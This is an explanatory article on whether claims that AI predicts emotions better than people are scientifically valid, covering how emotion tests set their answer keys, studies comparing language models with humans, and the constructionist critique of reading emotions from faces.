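# Are claims that AI predicts emotions better than people scientifically valid?

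## What it means to predict an emotion better than a person

Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels now from cues such as the face, the voice, words or bodily signals. Emotion prediction, in the narrow sense, means inferring what someone feels or will feel from a situation or a message, but the term is also used for all of these tasks, including recognition. Since 2024 several research groups have reported that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, outscore people on tests of emotional understanding. Critics dispute what those scores mean, largely because of how the tests' correct answers are determined.

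That decision can be hard. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, asked 27 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to evaluate a web form. The researchers had rigged the form to reject the students' entries, display a made-up statistic that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes, and end in a series of CAPTCHAs that accepted no answer. A prompt then asked each student to look at the camera and explain the delay. The students reported significant frustration afterwards, but close to 90% of them had smiled while frustrated.

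When a person or machine judges what one of those smiling students feels, the student is the target and the judge is the observer. A panel watching the clip with the sound off might well say she was delighted. A psychologist who knew about the form would say she was frustrated, and so would the student herself. Any of these answers could serve as the ground truth, the answer used to mark predictions right or wrong. A system could do very well by one of them and fail by another on the same clip.

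### Five answer keys

A researcher can avoid this problem by telling an actor to look angry and recording "angry" as the correct answer, which leaves no doubt about the label. Posed expressions are a reasonable way to test whether a system recognizes the conventional signals of an emotion, but they can't show that people give those signals when they feel it. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) makes the same point about film stills, since actors who perform an emotion don't necessarily feel it.

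Hoque and colleagues could measure the difference between acted and natural expressions because they had also recorded 15 corporate employees describing a frustrating memory, and had encouraged them to show the frustration. Close to 90% of these employees did not smile. The best classifier sorted the acted clips into frustration, delight and neutral with 88% accuracy. On the students' natural clips, the best result was 48%, where guessing would have given about a third. The samples were tiny (45 acted clips and 72 natural ones), so the exact figures deserve little weight, but all five classifiers did much worse on the natural clips.

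A consensus label uses the majority or average judgement of observers instead of the instruction to the actor. The best-known example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which shows 36 photographs of the eye region of a face and offers four words for each. The developers set its answer key without using what the people in the photographs felt. According to *Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?*, they wrote the candidate words themselves and tried them on eight judges. They kept an item only if at least five judges chose the intended word and no more than two chose any one of the wrong words. They then settled the final items by consensus in a large population sample.

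Such labels are popular in large part because they are convenient. According to *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025), outside annotators are easier to obtain than self-reports, several of them can label the same moment, and they work from visible behaviour, much as a model does. There is also a principled reason to use these labels. For the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset, *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (2019) collected both speakers' own ratings and observers' ratings of the same videos, but analysed only the observers' because perceived emotion is arguably what an affective computer should aim to recognise. This seems right if the job is to tell a speaker how she comes across. Researchers usually support a consensus label by reporting inter-rater agreement, which is how often, or how closely, independent observers give the same judgement. High agreement shows that the label is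 stable but not that it is true of the target, since a polite smile can mislead every observer.

Specialists can also set the correct answer themselves or derive it from a theory of emotion. Such an expert or theory key is useful for fictional people, who have no feelings to report. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, built a test called FACET from 480 expert-written items. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without offering any suggestions, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The key lists the junior colleague's emotion as "aversion/dissatisfaction", but most models answered "grievance". Because the colleague is fictional, whether the models were wrong depends on how far one trusts the experts.

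*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) compared emotion labels derived from psychological theory with ordinary people's judgments. The researchers generated short stories in which the theory determined the emotion, then asked 567 people questions about them. In the stories that varied how safe and how expected an outcome was, a participant picked the same emotion as the majority of the others 69% of the time. The theory's label agreed with the participants only 41% of the time, where chance was 25%. The researchers then dropped the theory's labels and scored the AI models against the majority answer.

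The fourth option is to ask the target. Self-report is the only one of the five keys that comes from the person who had the feeling, and psychologists call how closely an observer's judgement matches it empathic accuracy. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes the standard method, which William Ickes and his colleagues developed. The target watches a recording of her own conversation, pauses it wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and types in what it was. Observers watch the same recording, stopping at the same points to write down what they think she thought or felt. Judges then rate how similar each guess is to the target's own description.

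Outside annotators' labels can differ greatly from people's own reports of their emotions. For the customer service chats in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between participants' own labels and those of outside annotators averaged about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Participants often reported admiration, fear or relief that the annotators had not marked. A model's score can also depend on which set of labels it is compared with. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) used a vision-language model to describe the emotions of people working with a robot. The model's descriptions scored 0.860 for similarity to observers' labels in one study and 0.693 for similarity to users' own reports in another.

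Self-report is also an imperfect measure of feeling. Interviews for *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) suggest that self-image affects the answers, since participants who thought of themselves as emotionally stable responded less to the material and annotated it accordingly. Timing may also matter. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used two speech datasets to compare speakers' ratings of how calm or excited they were with observers' ratings. In one dataset, speakers rated themselves straight after a monologue, and their ratings had no agreement with observers' (a concordance of about −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the other, speakers rated themselves after re-watching their recordings, and the concordance was 0.56. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the difference to the delay, which is plausible because someone watching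 her own recording is partly an observer. But the second dataset was also acted, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

The remaining options are what the target does next and what her body does. Two participants in the rigged-form experiment said they had become so frustrated that they were reluctant to share a happy memory on camera afterwards. Companies and clinicians often care about this kind of later behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the target finding the right word. But it identifies the emotion poorly, because a student who abandons a form may be furious, bored or late for a class. Physiology has a similar problem. A pulse reading can show that something happened, but somebody still has to decide what to call it. *FEEL* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotion from bodily signals, still needed labels from experts or from the participants themselves. It converted those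 labels into arousal (how activated a person is) and valence (how pleasant the state is), and it acknowledges that this builds in assumptions about what bodily changes represent.

### Three tasks

Headlines about AI and emotion also conflate tasks that require different abilities. Naming the emotion in a face or voice is a perception task, and performance depends heavily on the type of cue. Hodges and Kezer review earlier experiments in which observers who only heard the person they were judging did about as well as those who had both sound and picture. Observers who had only a transcript did worse, but still beat those who had only the picture. A test built on silent photographs therefore leaves out sound, the cue that helps people most.

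People can infer an emotion from a described situation without seeing a face. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of Amy, who wants to attend the local state college while her parents prefer a private one. The private college admits her and the state college turns her down. Anyone who knows what she wanted can infer that she is disappointed, and someone who knows only the result and her disappointment can infer what she wanted. A test like this gives language models the situation as text, which is the form they handle best. The test's writer has also already chosen the facts that matter, whereas in real life an observer would have to find out that Amy preferred the state college.

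Forecasting how someone will react to a message is harder to test. If a friend is thinking of texting Amy that she got into the better school anyway, there is no correct answer until she reads it, and then only her own report or behaviour can show whether it comforted or hurt her. A majority vote on how a typical applicant would take the message can't establish how Amy will take it. This third task matters most for persuasion, and a high score on the other two is weak evidence of skill at it.

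FACET gives some reason for that caution, because it scores conversation separately from recognition and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the second-best accuracy of nine models on the Chinese recognition and reasoning items, at 63%, but came last in head-to-head comparisons of Chinese conversations. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored only 52% on the items but came second in conversation. Lv and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low ranking to its tendency to validate a feeling briefly and then give a structured menu of solutions. Even the conversation test doesn't quite measure forecasting, since a model can write a reply that judges like without predicting how the user will feel on reading it.

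### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" is similarly ambiguous about the human side of the comparison. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) made several of the possible comparisons separately on the Eyes Test. They ran GPT-4o, now an old model, 100 times and compared its scores with existing results from 17,680 people. The model got 90% correct, while the average individual got 71%.

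GPT-4o's lead nearly disappeared against the best individuals. Akben and colleagues report that it led 94% to 91% at the 97th percentile, but this compares the model's best runs with the best people. Its average run scored 90%, just below a person at the 97th percentile. That is still a very good score, but a weaker result than "beats experts" suggests.

GPT-4o did worse than people when both were tested in groups. Akben and colleagues drew random groups of 5 to 90 people, had each group vote on every photograph, and did the same with groups of GPT-4o runs. The human groups scored an estimated 99.8% and the GPT-4o groups 95.9%. Voting tends to cancel people's mistakes because different people make different ones, while repeated runs of one model tend to make the same ones. But the answer key to the Eyes Test is itself a consensus, so a large enough group of people should come close to a perfect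 score almost by construction.

The remaining comparison is with someone who knows the target. Hodges and Kezer point out that knowing a friend's religious beliefs, or how a co-worker feels about overtime, supports inferences nobody could make about a stranger. But familiarity doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men earned on average only about 20% of the available points for inferring their partners' thoughts, though the scale was strict and gave full marks only for essentially the same content. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested a weaker kind of closeness in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025). They asked social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, and found that readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race matched those labels somewhat better than other readers. Most tests compare AI with strangers,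 who are easier to outperform than a spouse or an old friend.

### Three theories and three positions

Which answer key seems reasonable depends partly on what one thinks an emotion is. Basic emotion theory holds that a small number of emotions, such as happiness, fear, anger, sadness, disgust and surprise, are evolved adaptations with characteristic expressions across cultures. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) traces this view to Darwin and notes that much of its evidence comes from people recognising facial expressions at rates above chance. If the theory is right, a photograph of a scowl can be enough to determine the correct answer.

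According to appraisal theory, a person's emotions come from how they evaluate an event, for example as helping or blocking a goal. Amy's rejection disappoints her because she wanted to go to that college. If she believed her own application had caused the rejection, she might feel regret instead. Most tests that use written situations are based on this reasoning.

On the constructionist view, the brain builds each instance of emotion from context, bodily state and learned concepts, so two instances of anger may share no single expression or bodily pattern. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida, who hold this view, compare emotion categories to "food", which groups things by their use rather than their appearance. Constructionists therefore see little value in an answer key that ignores the situation and the person.

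Three positions have formed around the recent results. The first is that AI already outperforms people, and its supporters can cite two studies. The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* presents work from Geneva and Bern in which six language models outscored people on standard tests of emotional intelligence. In *Reading between the lines*, by Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), models working from transcripts alone equalled or beat 127 students at judging the emotions in autobiographical stories. The second position is that no system can read emotions from faces, because the same facial movements accompany different feelings and the same feeling can come with different movements. The third is that the tests reward agreement with the majority, so a high score would measure how well a model has learned what people usually say about emotions. These positions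 are partly compatible. Someone could accept that a language model beats most strangers at reading a transcript and still think that a camera can't tell whether a smiling student is happy.

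## The case that AI already outperforms people

The best evidence that AI already outperforms people comes from three studies that appeared between September 2024 and August 2025. One used exam questions about emotional situations, another used photographs of people's eyes, and the third used short stories. In each study, language models outperformed people on at least part of the material. Even Psychiatric Times' *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026), a commentary on chatbots that mishandle vulnerable users, grants that chatbots consistently beat humans on the available tests of emotional intelligence.

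### Five exams

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests of what psychologists call ability emotional intelligence. These tests have right and wrong answers, unlike questionnaires that ask people how empathetic they think they are. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

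In two of the tests, test-takers identify what someone feels. Most items in the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) describe a situation in two or three sentences and offer five emotion words. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the choices are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The developers based their answers on appraisal theory, which associates relief with the end of something unwanted, so their answer is that Alfonso most likely feels relief.

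The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) has longer stories, whose characters feel two emotions together or in succession. In one, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. Her heart speeds up when the singer starts her favourite song, and she wishes the moment would never end. The test-taker chooses from five pairs of emotions, including joy and pride, and pleasure and interest. The answer key is based on patterns of thoughts, bodily changes and urges that theory and earlier research had linked to each emotion.

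In the other three tests, people choose what to do about a feeling. Each item in the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) lists four actions, and experts decided which one is most effective. The University of Geneva publicised the study with an item in the same style, in which a colleague steals Michael's idea and gets the credit. The best answer is to talk to the boss, rather than argue with the colleague, resent him in silence or steal an idea back.

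The remaining two are parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which uses workplace situations. The Regulation part describes something that upsets the test-taker and lists four thoughts. Psychologists consider two of them healthy, such as accepting the problem, and two unhealthy, such as blaming oneself. The test-taker picks two and earns half a point for each healthy one. The Management part describes someone else who is upset and offers five ways to respond, and its scoring key is based on a theory of conflict management.

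| Test | Source of the answer key | Human sample | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Appraisal theory | 200 Australian undergraduates | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Cue patterns from theory and research | 180 online workers | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Experts | 112 of the same Australian undergraduates | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | Research on healthy and unhealthy coping | 149 students and university staff | 56% | 86% |
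| GECo Management | Conflict management theory | 149 students and university staff | 45% | 75% |

All six models beat the human average on all five tests. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. Overall scores ranged from 76% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to 84% for OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same items, so their results are less independent than those of six people would be.

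Supporters can point out that none of the answer keys is a poll of ordinary people, so the study didn't simply grade the models on agreement with the crowd. A model that always gave the most popular answer could still do well, though, since the popular answer is often right. Supporters can also use the Management test to answer the suspicion that chatbots succeed by choosing whichever option sounds kindest. Its five options stand for accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding, and each is correct in four of the 20 situations. A test-taker who chose collaborating every time would score 20%, while the models averaged 75%.

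But the 25-point lead overstates the models' advantage at predicting emotions. On the two tests about what someone feels, the lead was 18 points. On the tests about handling feelings, it was 26 points for the STEM and 30 for each of the GECo tests.

The GECo questions are also about what people *would* think or do, so someone who knows that brooding doesn't help may still say he would brood. People scored only 56% on the Regulation test, where picking two thoughts at random earns 50% on average. Students and university staff probably know more than that about which thoughts are healthy, so it seems likely that many of them described their own habits while the models gave textbook answers.

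Another weakness is that the human scores came from the studies that first validated these tests, and most of those participants were undergraduates. But for the second half of their project, Schlegel and colleagues also gave the original tests to 467 British and American adults, using short versions of the STEM and STEU. These adults averaged 62%. The short versions make the comparison rough, but the models would still be ahead by almost 20 points.

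The models would not outscore everyone. Human scores on the GEMOK-Blends had a standard deviation of 18 points, equal to the models' lead. If scores on both tests roughly follow a bell curve, about one person in six does at least as well as the average model on the GEMOK-Blends, and about one in twelve on the STEU.

The models may also have deserved somewhat higher scores. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dalal and colleagues gave a language model the STEU and then asked people to judge some of its "wrong" answers. Some of those answers turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation. People's scores on the STEU might also rise if their wrong answers were judged this way.

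### Can a model write the exam?

A model could pass a test without knowing much about emotions, for example by picking up on how test-writers phrase the right option. Schlegel and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which they considered a more rigorous challenge. They told the model the correct answers to the items it had missed, then asked it for new scenarios, new answer options and a new key. It produced 105 items.

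To check whether the model had just reworded the original scenarios, the researchers had 434 people rate the similarity of more than 3,000 pairs of old and new ones. The raters found no close match among the originals for 88% of the new scenarios. Most of the others shared a setting or theme with an old item but differed in the details. For instance, in one ChatGPT-4 scenario a father watches his son falter at a piano recital, and in the nearest original a father watches his daughter skate.

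The 467 adults then took both an original test and its ChatGPT-4 version, without knowing that a machine had written one of them. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the ChatGPT-4 versions. People who did well on one version tended to do well on the other. The average correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that both versions ranked people identically.

That correlation may look modest, but the original tests are themselves noisy. In this sample, four of the five had a Cronbach's alpha between 0.41 and 0.57. This statistic measures how consistently a test's items rank people, and psychologists usually hope for at least 0.7. Two noisy tests can't be expected to agree very closely even if they measure the same thing. (The paper also reports a correlation of 0.46 for something else: items that people found easy tended to be easy for the models too.)

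The tests matched in difficulty only on average, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was far too easy, with people scoring 93% on it and 69% on the original. Its version of the GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the original, with people scoring 47% on it and 68% on the original, and on several items only a few people chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. The scores alone can't show whether those items were difficult or ChatGPT-4 had the wrong answer.

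Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the model is useful for drafting test items but can't replace the pilot studies that remove bad ones. This seems right. Writing a plausible exam takes some general knowledge of emotions, so the result makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT-4 had only learned to spot the right option. It is weaker evidence that the model can tell what a particular person feels.

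### Photographs of eyes

Akben and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people using images rather than text. GPT-4o scored 90% on the Eyes Test, against 71% for the average person, but the test dates from 2001 and its answers may have been in the model's training data. So the researchers also used a newer version, the Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which has 37 colour photographs of a more diverse group of people and uses simpler vocabulary. They believe this version came out too late for GPT-4o to have memorised it. GPT-4o scored 83% on it, against an average of 62% for 9,295 people, a slightly larger lead than on the old test.

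The researchers ran the tests in February 2025, and in half of the runs they first showed the model ten photographs with the correct answers. These examples came from the test itself, so the runs without them are the fairer comparison, though the choice hardly matters. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 89% on the original test and 81% on the multiracial one.

Comparing whole distributions instead of averages strengthens the result in one way, because even GPT-4o's worst run on the multiracial test scored 74%, while the median person scored 65%. The model was ahead by 32 points at the 10th percentile, 17 at the median and 5 at the 97th, so the highest-scoring people came close to its best runs.

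The best people still scored higher than GPT-4o's best runs on both tests. At least one person got every item right on the original test, where GPT-4o's best run scored 97%. On the multiracial test, the top human score was 97% and GPT-4o's was 92%. Akben and colleagues write at one point that the model's accuracy surpasses that of any individual, but their own data contradict this. Their percentile figures for the original test also need some caution, because they give 84% as GPT-4o's lowest score in any run but 77% as its 3rd percentile, and both can't be right. GPT-4o's average lead is large enough that neither problem casts doubt on it.

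Crowds of people beat crowds of GPT-4o runs on the multiracial test too, by 96.0% to 92.4%. A supporter of the AI case can reasonably discount this result, because for most everyday purposes the alternative to the model is one person, not a crowd of 90. The result matters more for decisions that people already make in groups. For those, Akben and colleagues favour combining people and GPT-4o. Crowds with nine people for every GPT-4o run scored highest, at 99.9% on the original test and 97.1% on the multiracial one. The gain over human-only crowds is negligible on the original test, where they were already almost perfect, and about one percentage point on the multiracial test.

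### Stories with a missing piece

Gandhi and colleagues tested reasoning about emotions in several directions. They started from a simple causal model in which what a person wants or believes (the appraisal) combines with what happens (the outcome) to produce an emotion, which may then show on the face. They turned this model into a template and used it to generate 1,280 short scenarios.

In the example of Amy's college applications, one slot in the template holds her preference for the state college, another holds the two colleges' decisions, and a third holds her emotion. If the preference slot held the private college instead, the same decisions that disappoint Amy would delight her, so a model that only associated rejection with sadness would often be wrong.

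The researchers can also leave out any part of the story and ask what it was. For example, if Amy wants to go to the state college and is disappointed, it probably rejected her. Some versions of the task add a picture of the character's expression.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer among the 567 participants, and the human score was the rate at which individual participants gave that answer.

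The results depended on which piece was missing:

- When the question was what had happened, the models' agreement with the most common answer reached 89.2%, and agreement among participants was 76.1%.
- When the question was what the character felt, the models only matched the participants.
- When the question was how safe the character had judged the situation to be, the models fell short, at 60.9% against 70.3%.

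In this study, the models outperformed people most clearly at inferring an event from an emotion. They tied with people on emotion prediction itself, where the test-taker knows the situation and has to name the feeling.

The study is nonetheless the source of the word "superhuman" in this debate. Gandhi and colleagues, who first posted the paper on 18 September 2024, put the word in quotation marks in their abstract and apply it to the models in some conditions. They define it narrowly, to mean that the models predicted the most common human answer better than the average human did. If 76 people out of 100 choose one answer and 24 choose another, a model that always picks the majority's answer will score 100% and the average person will score 76%, even if all 100 read the story sensibly.

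This is a more limited achievement than the word suggests, but it can still be useful. Someone drafting a rejection letter for a thousand applicants wants to know how most of them will take it, and a model that reliably anticipates the majority's reaction is a better guide than her own reaction.

The models also did better when the researchers told them to reason step by step before answering. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that general improvements in reasoning could make later models more accurate about emotions.

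Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, has found similar results. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a comparison of three models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding irony, hints and stories about odd behaviour, and equally well at tracking false beliefs. It did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something awkward without realising it.

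### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the three main studies several times. The newer models are much more capable in general, which should help the case for AI, but the evidence from 2026 is thinner and more mixed than one might expect.

The most favourable result comes from *CoMMET* (2026), a theory-of-mind benchmark that combines text with images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered every emotion question correctly, while people got 87.5%. Across all types of question, Opus 4.7 scored 93% and people 81%. Opus 4.7 did this without the images, which the human participants had.

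Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score on the emotion questions but not on the rest of the benchmark. Overall, it scored about the same as people when it had the images and lower when it didn't, and it scored well below people on questions about intentions. The human scores are simple fractions such as seven-eighths and one-quarter, which suggests that they are based on few questions or few people. Two models of different sizes answered every emotion question correctly, so those questions are too easy to show how large the models' advantage is.

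FACET, the test of 480 expert-written items, was much harder for the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on recognition and reasoning, at only 64% in Chinese and 57% in English. No model scored above 57% in either language on the part that Lv and colleagues call emotion prediction.

The models did worst on hidden emotions, which a character feels but doesn't openly express. No model scored above 38% on these in English. GPT-5 scored 58% in Chinese but 32% on the same items in English, so either the models depend heavily on wording or the experts' answers make less sense outside a Chinese setting.

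These scores don't compare models with people, so 38% could still be superhuman if the average person would get 30%. But FACET does rule out the idea, which someone might easily take from *CoMMET*, that language models have more or less mastered reading emotions from text.

### What the researchers conclude

Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us* reported the five-exam study as finding that AI "understands emotions better than we do". In the paper itself, Schlegel and colleagues conclude more cautiously that language models can give answers "consistent with accurate knowledge" about emotions and how to regulate them. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, their account of the work for a wider audience, they ask whether models can "emulate" human emotional intelligence.

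They still think the practical implications are large. In their view, the models can at least reason accurately about feelings, which is the cognitive part of empathy, and this is enough for many purposes. A chatbot can help someone feel heard whether or not it feels anything itself.

They also argue that models are more consistent than people. People read emotions worse when they are tired, distracted or in a bad mood, and they sometimes misread each other on purpose, for instance when the truth would threaten a relationship. A model, they argue, can perform at its best every time. The scores support this to a degree. DeepSeek V3, for example, scored 90% on the GEMOK-Blends in all ten attempts.

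But the models showed this consistency on ten identical copies of a tidy multiple-choice test. Schlegel and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's performance, and they warn that real conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete. Their tests don't show whether a model can use what it learned about someone earlier in a long conversation. The tests also come from Australia and Switzerland, so an answer they score as correct might be bad advice elsewhere. Because nobody can see how the models arrive at their answers, good results from one version don't guarantee good results from the next.

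Akben and colleagues think GPT-4o's lead in their own study reflects the limits of the eyes tests as much as what AI can do. When scores approach 100%, a test can no longer measure differences in skill, so expert humans may have finer abilities that these photographs don't capture. They expect GPT-4o and human experts would differ considerably in natural settings, and they recommend the model for screening large numbers of images where mistakes do little harm. They would rely on groups of people for clinical diagnosis or security checks, because they estimate GPT-4o would misread about 7% of expressions.

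Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the models have acquired a "human-like understanding" of emotions, and they note that they tested only a few of the 47 appraisals that other psychologists have catalogued. Although their abstract uses the word "superhuman", they say that AI might one day understand other people's emotions better than people do.

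## The case that faces do not reveal emotions, and the reply

GPT-4o outscored most people at matching words to photographs of eyes, but it can use that skill to recognize emotions only if eyes show what someone feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a founder of constructionism, has long argued that faces show much less about emotions than most people believe. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence and presents this argument at length.

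They set out to test the belief that each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) has its own facial expression, which an observer can use to tell what someone feels. They found this belief in posters for preschool children, in the training of American airport security agents, and on the website of Microsoft's Emotion API, a service for detecting feelings in video of faces. In 2018 Microsoft described the emotions it detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". They also give the Eyes Test as an example.

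Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry some information about emotion. They read the evidence as showing that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. The dispute is about how much more often, and whether that is enough to tell what a particular person feels.

### Four conditions

Anyone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy is reasoning backwards, from an effect to its supposed cause. To do this well, they need to know how likely a smiling person is to be happy. Experiments on how people express emotions usually measure how likely a happy person is to smile. These probabilities can be very different, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professional basketball. The two are easy to confuse. For example, one diagram in the 2019 review defines "positive predictive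 value" as the probability that an angry person is scowling, but the term usually means the probability that a scowling person is angry.

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring an emotion from an expression. One is reliability, which means, for example, that angry people must usually scowl. They count a rate of 70–90% as strong support for the common belief, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak, following earlier researchers on both sides of the debate.

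The expression also has to be specific, meaning that people rarely scowl when they are not angry. A scowl is not specific to anger if it often accompanies sadness, confusion, indigestion or an attempt to influence someone. Both patterns have to hold across studies and populations, including infants, people blind from birth and people in small, remote societies.

The remaining condition, validity, requires independent evidence that the person really is angry, preferably evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's report, including that person's. Researchers almost never test this, so the review covers only the other three conditions. Validity in this sense may be impossible to establish if Barrett's theory is right, since she holds that no bodily or facial pattern marks every instance of anger. It would then be unfair to hold the lack of such evidence against faces in particular.

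The reviewers concluded that the common belief fails on reliability, specificity and generality. How people express each of the six emotions varies substantially across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. A scowl often communicates something other than an emotion.

Basic emotion theorists accept this variation. Barrett and colleagues quote two of them, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. In the basic-emotion account, anger has a typical expression of furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, and people depart from it when they hide their anger or follow their culture's rules about showing it.

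Constructionists think there is no typical expression underneath the one a person shows. Someone angry about an obstacle may get past it more easily by smiling than by scowling, and on this view her smile expresses anger as much as a scowl would. The two theories explain differently why most of the students with the rigged web form smiled while frustrated, but under either theory, software that labels those smiles as happiness is wrong.

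### What a scowl is worth

Barrett's most quoted figure is that people in Western studies scowl on only 35% of the occasions when they are angry, as reported in InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on her latest paper. That would count as weak evidence by the standards of the 2019 review.

A simple calculation shows how little a scowl can then reveal. Suppose a camera records office workers who are angry in 10% of the recorded moments and who scowl in 10% of the other moments because they are concentrating, confused or facing the sun. Both figures are assumptions, and only the 35% comes from research.

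Out of 1,000 moments, the workers are angry in 100 and scowl in 35 of them. They are not angry in the other 900 and scowl in 90 of those. The camera therefore records 125 scowls, of which 35 are angry. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(anger | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.10) / (0.35 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.28

A scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 28%, so it is evidence of anger. But if software reported anger at every scowl, 72% of those reports would be wrong, and it would miss 65 of the 100 angry moments. The absence of a scowl would be even weaker evidence, lowering the probability only from 10% to about 7%.

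The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Moments when people are angry (assumed) | Scowling when not angry (assumed) | Chance that a scowling person is angry |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 28% |
| 10% | 2% | 66% |
| 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 2% | 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 10% | 78% |

Even though most angry people don't scowl, a scowl would be fairly good evidence of anger if people almost never scowled otherwise. It would be worthless if they scowled just as often when calm. Specificity therefore matters at least as much as the 35% figure. Even if the workers scowled every time they were angry, a scowl would indicate anger only 53% of the time under the original assumptions, because calm workers would still produce 90 of the 190 scowls.

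The last row could describe people who have just heard an insult. An observer who knows about the insult has good reason to suspect anger before seeing anyone's face, and a scowl then makes her fairly confident. An observer who sees only the face has to start from a much lower probability of anger.

A person looking at the same face has the same evidence as a machine, and can also make serious mistakes with it. At the trial of Melissa Lucio, whom Texas sentenced to death in 2008, a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze meant guilt. Barrett and her colleagues concluded that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a facial expression. InternetUA reports that this conclusion helped to stop Lucio's execution in 2022, though an appeals court refused this year to overturn her conviction.

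The argument that faces do not reveal emotions can't refute the claim that AI reads faces better than people do. If faces are poor evidence of emotion, people must read them badly too, and a machine could be more accurate than people while still being wrong most of the time. The argument does undermine the inference that AI is reliable enough to use because it outperforms people.

### Why machine learning did not settle the dispute

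In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100% because the program had to divide its answer among a fixed list of emotions, so they are less like measurements than they look.

Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) uses this example to introduce a new paper by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Scientists had hoped that machine learning would end a century of argument about how to classify emotions. According to InternetUA, Barrett and her colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both the basic-emotion and the constructionist camps and concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples that the researchers had built into them.

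A researcher who believes in six basic emotions might collect photographs of six expressions, label them with six words and train a classifier to sort them. If the classifier is 95% accurate, it has shown that the six groups of photographs look different from one another, which is why the researcher chose them. The accuracy doesn't measure how often angry people look like the photographs labelled "anger". Computer-generated faces make the problem worse, since each face is made to fit its label.

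Unsupervised methods look for groups in data without using labels supplied by a researcher. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) used both these methods and supervised ones, which need labels, to examine whether machine learning can discover the true categories of emotion. But researchers still have to choose what data to collect for an unsupervised method and interpret the groups it finds.

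*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) compared 30 components that AI models had learned for representing emotions with people's ratings on 34 emotion categories and 14 dimensions, which are continuous scales such as how pleasant a feeling is. Many components matched both kinds of rating. One, for example, correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear. The researchers presented this as a "data-driven, computational reconciliation" of the debate over whether emotions are categories or points on a scale.

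The result may well be right about how people think about emotions. But the models learned from material that people produced, and the researchers interpreted the components using categories and dimensions that other psychologists had drawn up. It isn't surprising that a model trained on human descriptions would reflect both ways of describing emotions, so the result isn't independent evidence about what happens when someone gets angry.

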